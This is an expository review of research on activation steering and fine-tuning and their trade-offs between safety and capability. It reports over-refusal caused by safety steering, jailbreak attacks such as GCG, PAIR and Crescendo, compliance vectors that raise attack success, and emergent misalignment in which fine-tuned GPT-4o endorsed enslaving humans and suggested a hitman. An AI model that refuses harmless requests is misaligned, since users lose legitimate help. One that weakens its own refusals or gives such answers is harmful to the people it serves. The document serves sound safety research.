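The loss on MMLU may be partly avoidable. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for its main goal and the quality of its text, without looking at MMLU. On Llama 3 8B, A-LQR raised truthfulness by 18 points with no loss on MMLU. On Qwen2.5-14B, ODESteer reached 75.0% truthfulness and lost less than a point on MMLU. A-LQR was 5.8 points more truthful than ODESteer on that model but scored 6.4 points lower on MMLU.

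## Does steering for safety make a model refuse too much or reason worse?

The simplest way to steer a model toward safety is to add a refusal vector to its activations on every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on three chat models in *AlphaSteer*. To compute each model's vector, they took 720 harmful prompts and subtracted the model's average activations on the prompts it answered from its average on those it refused. With the vector added, Llama 3.1 8B refused every jailbreak in their test, up from about half, but it answered only 4% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 92%. The results for Gemma 2 9B were similar.

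Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of the safe prompts, but it solved only 1 of 100 GSM8K problems, down from 96. The judge counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so an over-refusal test alone would have missed most of the damage.

### Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a more precise refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. Theirs had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active for any one token. To steer, they set the refusal feature to a fixed value $\alpha$, converted the features back into an activation, and restored whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. The net effect is

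$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's original value and $d_i$ its direction in activation space. Most of the time $z_i$ is zero, so this is close to adding a fixed steering vector with strength $\alpha$.

To find the feature, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed 52 features that were active while it refused. They raised the activation of each one in turn and chose the feature that increased refusals most on a sample of 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test that includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

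| Version of Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
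| Steered, strength 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Steering at strength 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard by 38 points, but it raised refusals of safe ones by 62. Safety instructions barely affected the capability scores, though they caused more over-refusal on XSTest than steering did. The instructions worked slightly better than steering against Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. They cut its success rate from 56% to 29%, while the stronger steering cut it to 33%.

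The steered model's capability scores fell because its answers got worse, not because it refused more. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers to MMLU, TruthfulQA or GSM8K. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other. Its accuracy in high-school world history fell from 81% to 27%, which is close to chance. In college mathematics, where it started much closer to chance, its accuracy fell only from 35% to 30%.

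O'Brien and colleagues also found damage when they amplified a feature unrelated to safety, one for Western philosophy. The benchmark losses were sometimes even larger than with safety steering, and the model's output credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with one refusal feature sharply lowered its GSM8K score, but only at higher strengths. At strength 1, the model refused 8 percentage points more of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts, and its GSM8K score did not fall. At 2.5, it refused 20 points more, and GSM8K dropped from 79% to 61%. At 3, GSM8K was down to 7%, although MMLU was still at 53%. The paper's main table gives the over-refusal rate on XSTest at strength 2.5 as 60.65%, but the appendix gives 8.00%. The larger number is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score in the same row.

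### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

One remedy is to steer the model toward refusal only when a prompt is unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and steered at strength 12 only on those labeled unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts and 9.1% of its safe ones. Its scores recovered to 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K.

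Most of the side effects therefore came from steering prompts that didn't need it. The classifier missed some unsafe prompts, so the model refused fewer unsafe prompts than it did under constant steering. Wild Guard's creators also built the classifier, so it probably works better on the Wild Guard test than on unfamiliar prompts. A jailbreak that the classifier misses also avoids the steering.

A variant without a classifier failed. The researchers multiplied the refusal feature's natural value instead of setting it to a constant, hoping to amplify refusal only on prompts the model already tended to refuse. When they multiplied it by 500, Phi-3 Mini refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, and its MMLU score fell to 1.8%. The feature must be slightly active even on ordinary exam questions.

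Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, needs no separate classifier. It adds the refusal vector $v$ only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation $h$ and the condition vector $c$, which represents harmful requests, passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h,c) > \theta \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

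The developer has to choose the threshold and whether similarities above or below it trigger steering. Lee and colleagues warn that the method is highly sensitive to such settings. A prompt that wrongly triggers steering is steered at full strength, and even a correct trigger may not produce a refusal if the refusal vector is poor.

### How AlphaSteer protects harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a learned matrix that computes a different push for each activation. Sheng and colleagues construct it so that the push is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones:

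1. Run about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model and record the activation at each prompt's last token.
2. Find the directions in which these activations are smallest. The researchers typically keep 60% of all directions and build a matrix $P$ that erases everything outside them. Little of a harmless activation survives.
3. Record activations for about 2,000 harmful prompts and fit a second matrix $\Delta$ that turns what survives of them into the refusal vector $r$, so that $\Delta P x \approx r$. A penalty on large values limits overfitting.
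4. Steer every prompt with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\Delta P x$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the second was always zero for harmless prompts. $P$ would set the first number to zero and keep the second. A harmless activation of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), so steering adds nothing. A harmful activation of (5, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $\Delta$ turns into the refusal vector. A borderline activation of (5, 1) gets half the refusal vector, whereas CAST would add either the full vector or nothing. Real harmless activations are never exactly zero in the directions that $P$ keeps, so steering still changes them somewhat.

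The table gives the results for refusal and capability. The jailbreak column shows the average result across seven attacks, each applied to 100 harmful questions. AlpacaEval compares each version with the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
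| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
| | CAST | 81% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 67% | 96% |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 71.6% | 4.5% | 2% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 44% | 79% |
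| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 99% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73% | 76.4% | 24.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 48.5% | 43% | 79% |

AlphaSteer blocked over 90% of the jailbreaks and stayed within three points of the original model on every capability and over-refusal test. The two maths tests used only 100 questions each, which is enough to rule out a large loss but not one of a few points. Sheng and colleagues also included 900 problems from MATH's training set in the harmless prompts they used to build the method. Both maths tests therefore measured an ability that AlphaSteer was built to protect, and the results are weaker evidence about abilities those prompts did not cover.

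With CAST, none of the three models solved any maths problems, although they answered nearly as many of XSTest's safe prompts as the original models did. Sheng and colleagues explain that CAST misclassified the problems as harmful and made the models refuse them. But they don't report how often maths problems triggered CAST's condition, and misclassification may not fully explain the result. Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems when Sheng and colleagues applied their own refusal vector to every prompt, so CAST's vector must have been more disruptive, or something else went wrong. CAST also depends heavily on its settings, and Sheng and colleagues, who were testing it against their own method, may have chosen a poor threshold.

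AlphaSteer has a weakness of its own. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, argue that it is prone to overfitting when data are scarce, because its matrix has as many entries as the square of the activation's length. For Llama 3.1 8B that is about 16.8 million per layer. Their alternative trains a small classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text, and uses its estimated probability $g(x)$ to set how much of the steering to apply to each token:

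$$x' = (1 - g(x))\,x + g(x)\,T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the activation after any ordinary steering method. The steering strength can therefore rise partway through an answer that turns toxic, whereas a decision based on the prompt alone is made before the toxicity appears. They report less toxicity and less loss of performance than with CAST or AlphaSteer. They mainly apply the method to toxic language, though, and a method that removes insults may not stop a model from politely answering a dangerous question.

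### Steering models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and harmful content can appear in those steps as well as in the answer. For example, a model can work through the details of a poisoning and then refuse to help. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had two judge models score both the reasoning and the final answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). They counted either part as unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle.

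The steering method computes one vector per principle by subtracting the average activation on unsafe examples from the average on safe ones. It adds a vector only if the prompt's activation is closer to the unsafe average for that principle than to the safe one. A question about forging a passport might trigger the vector for legal compliance but not the one for medical misinformation. The method steers once, at the last layer, before the model starts to write.

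They tested it on three open models, using about 2,000 prompts from the same sources as the training data and 2,000 from other sources. The counts below combine the two sets. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe final answers | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 887 → 548 | 1,012 → 831 | −15.2 | +0.7 | −2.5 | 55.2% → 49.6% |
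| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 952 → 567 | 992 → 551 | −4.0 | +3.6 | −4.9 | 74.4% → 72.7% |
| MiMo-7B | 559 → 174 | 526 → 324 | −4.4 | −13.3 | −8.2 | 63.0% → 54.4% |

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B had the best trade-off. By the researchers' overall measure, its unsafe outputs fell by 41%, while its average accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Accuracy fell by four to five points on two of the three tests, but a gain on GSM8K raised the average. MiMo-7B lost 8.6 points on average. Its MMLU score started at 29.5%, barely above guessing, so that test could show little further loss.

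Their metrics don't include an over-refusal rate, so some of the safety gain may come from refusing harmless requests.

Steering can also appear to make a model safer when it has only damaged the text. In a side experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, the researchers kept steering through the first eight tokens of the answer, and the share of unsafe outputs fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 40 points with the normal method. They rejected that setting after reading the outputs and finding repetitive or off-topic text, which the judge had probably passed because it contained nothing usable.

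The side experiments support steering selectively, though they used only 20 prompts per condition. Applying all 20 vectors to every prompt cut the smaller DeepSeek model's unsafe rate by 5 points, compared with 45 points for selective steering. For the larger model, the reductions were 25 and 40 points, a difference of three prompts. Unnecessary steering can therefore weaken the safety benefit as well as harm capability.

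### Do fine-tuned models pay the same price?

Models that have had only ordinary safety training also refuse harmless requests. Before any steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, and Gemma 2 9B failed to answer 18%. O'Brien and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both found a rate of about 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was under 3%. Safety training is probably the cause, but nobody tested the same models without it, so we can't tell from these figures how much it raised the rates.

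Sheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after additional fine-tuning to refuse harmful prompts. The fine-tuning used the same amount of data as AlphaSteer. They also tested Circuit Breaker, which trains a LoRA add-on to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH | GSM8K |
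|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| Refusal training | 69% | 90.0% | 31.4% | 27% | 79% |
| Circuit Breaker | 84% | 84.8% | 23.7% | 18% | 48% |

Refusal training hardly increased over-refusal, but it made the model's open-ended answers much worse and lowered its MATH score by 18 points. A drop that large on 100 questions is unlikely to be chance. The model's score barely fell on GSM8K, which has easier problems, so the drop would not have shown up in a test of simple arithmetic reasoning.

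Circuit Breaker lowered maths scores much more in some models than in others. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 96% to 17%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell only from 79% to 73%. Fine-tuning can therefore do as much harm as badly targeted steering. However, these results are for a method that competes with the researchers' own, and training on more ordinary conversation and maths might have reduced the losses, as changing the training mix did for InstructGPT.

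In reasoning models, this loss has become known as the "safety tax", after a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues subtitled "Safety Alignment Makes Your Large Reasoning Models Less Reasonable". *Chain of Risk* found similar losses from steering. It compared steered models only with the originals, so its results can't show whether fine-tuning the same models would have caused larger losses.

### When adjustable strength helps

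Steering and fine-tuning both preserve a model's abilities best when the developer supplies examples of what should stay the same. AlphaSteer uses harmless prompts to find directions it can safely change, and developers can mix harmless tasks into fine-tuning data. Steering also has the advantage of adjustable strength, since weak steering is enough to stop some attacks.

The GCG attack appends a string of odd-looking tokens, found by automated search, to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues raised two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to a strength of only 4. GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's score dropped by three points on MMLU and rose by two on GSM8K. However, they had optimized the attack strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who searched against the steered one might do better.

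PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, was much harder to stop. Steering a single feature at strength 4 lowered the attack's success rate only from 91% to 87%. Strength 12 lowered it to 10%, but Phi-3 Mini then solved barely a third of the GSM8K problems. A developer could reserve strong steering for prompts that a classifier flags, or use a moderate strength when the classifier is unsure.

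## Can steering toward another goal make a model less safe?

Steering a model toward a goal unrelated to safety, such as reducing bias or getting answers in a fixed format, may make it help with harmful requests more often. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes carries the same risk.

### Measuring many side effects at once

Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety to look for side effects across 18 datasets, which they group into nine "perspectives":

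- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, or agreeing with toxic statements about groups of people
- implicit bias, or relying on stereotypes
- intrinsic hallucination, or contradicting a text in the prompt
- extrinsic hallucination, or making up facts
- social behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring a brand or prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and distorting an opinion when rephrasing it
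- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

One study steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce five behaviours: two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, and refusal. It tested five methods on each behaviour. CAA, PCA and LAT all add a vector to the activations but compute it differently. DIM removes a direction from the activations, and ACE moves each activation's position along that direction to the average for prompts without the behaviour.

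Two scores summarize the results:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{main}}|}\sum_{d\in P_{\text{main}}}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{d\in P_{\text{other}}}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. $P_{\text{main}}$ contains the datasets for the intended goal, and $P_{\text{other}}$ contains the rest.

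Suppose steering raises one target dataset from 60% to 80%, which is half of the possible gain, and another from 90% to 92%, which is a fifth. Effectiveness is the average, 0.35. If three other datasets change by +1, −2 and −12 points, entanglement is about 0.07. Squaring the changes gives the 12-point drop most of the weight and removes the sign, so a 12-point improvement would give the same score. Entanglement therefore measures how much steering changed performance on the other datasets, whether or not the changes were harmful.

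Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most. Their average entanglement was over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest decline, 76%, was in a social behaviour. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, whatever the steering goal. This is only modest evidence that steering leaves reasoning intact, because the two main reasoning tests were multiple choice and the researchers had excluded settings with a high KL divergence from the unsteered model.

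Without that KL filter, steering was more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which the researchers ran without the filter, was as effective on refusal as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias, because bias questions resemble the ordinary prompts that should not trigger it.

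In the refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, so the results don't show the side effects of steering a model toward safety. They didn't try to increase refusals because that can make a model refuse everything, and the unsteered models already refused nearly all the harmful requests. An effectiveness of 50% means that the steered model answers about half of the harmful requests it used to refuse. ACE and DIM exceeded 50% in Llama and Qwen. The side effects included more flattery and more attempts to prolong conversations, and scores on everyday morality fell by as much as 26%.

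The hallucination experiments show that steering toward a harmless goal can make a model less safe. Steering Llama to stick to the text in its prompt left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral questions, even with conditional steering. Hallucination steering also shifted the political slant of answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when steering has very little effect. For example, LAT scored 8.4 for reducing bias in Qwen, although no method closed more than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score on bias.

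### Steering for format and compliance

Even a steering vector for formatting can weaken a model's refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. On prompts that asked for JSON, the share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74%. On 400 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.5%.

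They also built a vector for compliance from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. Steering with it cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but raised its attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The harm outweighs the benefit, since the model rarely refused harmless prompts to begin with. The rise in attack success is less surprising than the JSON result, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed.

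Both vectors changed next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals usually begin. This may explain why formatting matters, since an opening curly bracket takes the place of an apology that could begin a refusal.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce over-refusal without losing safety. They included harmful requests paired with refusals in the examples used to build their vectors. They chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap between the share of harmless prompts the model answered and the share of harmful prompts it answered. The table shows the results for one of their five methods, which adds the average difference in activations. An answer counts as safe if a judge model detects nothing harmful in it.

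| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

A test with only plain requests would have missed most of the damage. The capability tests also showed little sign of it. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell by 7 points and the others by 3 or less, and the researchers found none of these changes statistically significant.

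All five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks in every model. Llama 3.1 8B started with a safety score of 55% and lost 19 to 30 percentage points. The paper's text gives these losses as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting score.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that the methods fail because disguising a harmful request moves its activations closer to those of harmless prompts, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer borderline prompts also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. They found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt. The models used relevant information more faithfully, but irrelevant information also misled them more often.

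### Steering toward unrelated traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57% or fell by as much as 50%. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain requests but often exceeded 30 points under simple jailbreaks.

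Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, which is easy to explain. Other effects are harder to predict from the trait. For example, steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate. It also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts in the Qwen models, so the lower rate partly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

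How closely a steering vector pointed along the model's refusal direction was a better predictor of safety. Vectors that pointed away from it made the model less safe. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, but the smallest model showed no clear relationship. These figures come from the attack with the clearest pattern, so they probably overstate how well the method predicts safety in general.

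The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25%. The overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it directly accounts for only a small part of the damage. This may be because refusal depends on several directions, or because later layers partly restore the removed part.

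### Repairing the vector

Li and Kasneci, two of the researchers behind that study, later looked for a better direction to remove. They started with CAA vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. For each vector $v$, they searched for a direction $\hat r$ of length one and removed the part of the vector along it:

$$v^* = v - (\hat r\cdot v)\,\hat r$$

They then rescaled the result to the original length. To find $\hat r$, they solved

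$$\min_{\hat r} L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon,\quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

The first term measures how much steering lowers the probability of typical refusal words on harmful prompts. $L_{\text{effect}}$ is the KL divergence between the answers under the repaired and original vectors on prompts about the intended behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is how much change the researchers allow. The last term measures how much steering increases refusal words on harmless prompts. The paper calls the method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same abbreviation.

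The table shows attack success rates over all three behaviours and seven scenarios, one of which used plain requests. "Worst" is the highest rate in any combination.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, mean (worst) | Qwen2.5-14B, mean (worst) | Llama 3.1 8B, mean (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
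| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

A steered model can be much less safe in the worst case than on average. With the original vectors, Llama answered 12.5% of harmful requests on average, but more than half in the worst case.

The repair also worked on three kinds of attack left out of the training. In the tests, no attack's success rate was more than 4.6 points above its rate on the unsteered model, even at 1.5 times the strength used for the table. As scored by a judge model, the repaired vectors kept on average 105% of their intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. Compared with the original vectors, they raised over-refusal on XSTest by about four points at most and hardly changed it on everyday instructions.

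The limits on side effects were essential. Without either limit, Llama's corrigibility vector lowered the attack success rate slightly below the unsteered level, but it raised over-refusal by 50 points and made the model less corrigible than it was without steering.

Li and Kasneci conclude that steering reduces safety through a separable part of the vector, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the repair works. Both Qwen models became safer than before steering, so the repair did more than undo the damage. Removing a direction can add a push toward refusal that the original vector lacked. Suppose a vector's first number represents the intended behaviour and its second represents refusal. The vector (1, 0) has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling. The new vector keeps most of the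 intended push but also pushes toward refusal.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a simple push toward refusal would have the opposite effect when the sign of the steering strength changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vectors lowered attack success under most attacks at both positive and negative strengths.

### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Fine-tuning a model toward another goal can also make it less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction data unrelated to harmful requests. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

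One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama less safe.

Adding refusal examples helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 of them mixed into Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless.

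For Llama 2 7B Chat, the increases are about as large as the 11.5-point rise that Xiong and colleagues found with JSON steering. The studies used different requests and judges, and the changes had different purposes, so the similarity doesn't show that the two methods are equally risky.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also cause damage that tests of refusal miss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

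On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but close to zero for weaker models. Most steering research uses small models, so it could miss effects that appear mainly in stronger ones.

Betley and colleagues suspect that the change depends on the intent the training examples imply, since the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. They found no similar effect when they trained the model on secure code, or on examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

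The models trained on insecure code were broadly misaligned, but they usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with such requests without becoming broadly misaligned. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe in other ways, and the same may be true of a steered model.

The misalignment also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score on a question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test questions. In this respect, narrow fine-tuning resembles a fixed steering vector.

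### Why safety scores need capability scores beside them

Fine-tuning for a harmless task doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks with checkable answers, and tested their safety on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data, then fell. By the end of training, both 8B models were about as safe as before. A study that stops training after one pass, as Qi and colleagues did in their main test, may test a model near its least safe point.

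Some models appeared less safe because they had become less capable. After training on ARC's multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful prompts with a single letter. The judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. A judge can also make the opposite error and label broken output safe, as probably happened in *Chain of Risk*.

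Whether a model looks less safe also depends on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked much safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to keep a model safe during fine-tuning. It takes the difference in weights between a chat model and its version without safety training, and treats that difference as the part of weight space that matters for safety. If a LoRA update doesn't fit that part closely enough, SafeLoRA keeps only the portion that does.

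The table compares the most accurate version of each model under LoRA and SafeLoRA. Science10k consists of science questions with worked answers.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA → SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 35.8% → 32.7% | 11.2% → 7.2% |
| | Science10k | 55.4% → 47.4% | 10.8% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
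| | Science10k | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% |
| | Science10k | 75.3% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% |
| | Science10k | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made every model safer after training on maths, and it made both Qwen models more accurate. After training on science, it made the two 8B models less accurate and less safe.

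The paper also reports the safest SafeLoRA version of each model, which makes the method look safer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness rate on GSM8K falls to 2.5%, but its accuracy drops to 49.7%. The researchers give no equivalent figure for LoRA, so comparing this version with the most accurate LoRA model would be unfair.

The accuracy scores also call for some caution. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 46% of the GSM8K problems here, compared with about 80% in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have lowered some scores. Part of the gain from fine-tuning therefore probably came from learning the answer format the scoring program expected.

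## Which abilities has steering been shown to damage?

Steering has lowered models' scores on knowledge questions, mathematics, retrieving facts from long texts and summarising articles. Some of these losses are barely measurable, while others remove most of the ability. The same method can cause either, depending on how researchers apply it.

### Knowledge questions

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is one of the few steering studies of a large commercial model. It examined 29 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers added each feature's direction to the residual stream, one at a time, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

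Accuracy stayed roughly steady between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Their accuracy estimates were noisy because they sampled only ten answers per question, so they could have missed a loss of a point or two inside the range.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) includes sample answers that show how the damage looks to a user. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they strengthened a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model wrote several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a note about women in nursing. At strength 12, it wrote about men in elementary education instead of completing the sentence.

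Steering also had side effects at strengths that preserved accuracy. Raising the same feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

Prompting had similar side effects. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when the prompt told it to generally support abortion rights, and 51% when the prompt told it to generally oppose them. The model probably associates the two opinions, so steering or prompting it towards one also affects the other.

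*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses on MMLU with Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a request such as "be funny" into a change to the model's activations. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature.

The researchers tried 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

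| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Request in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
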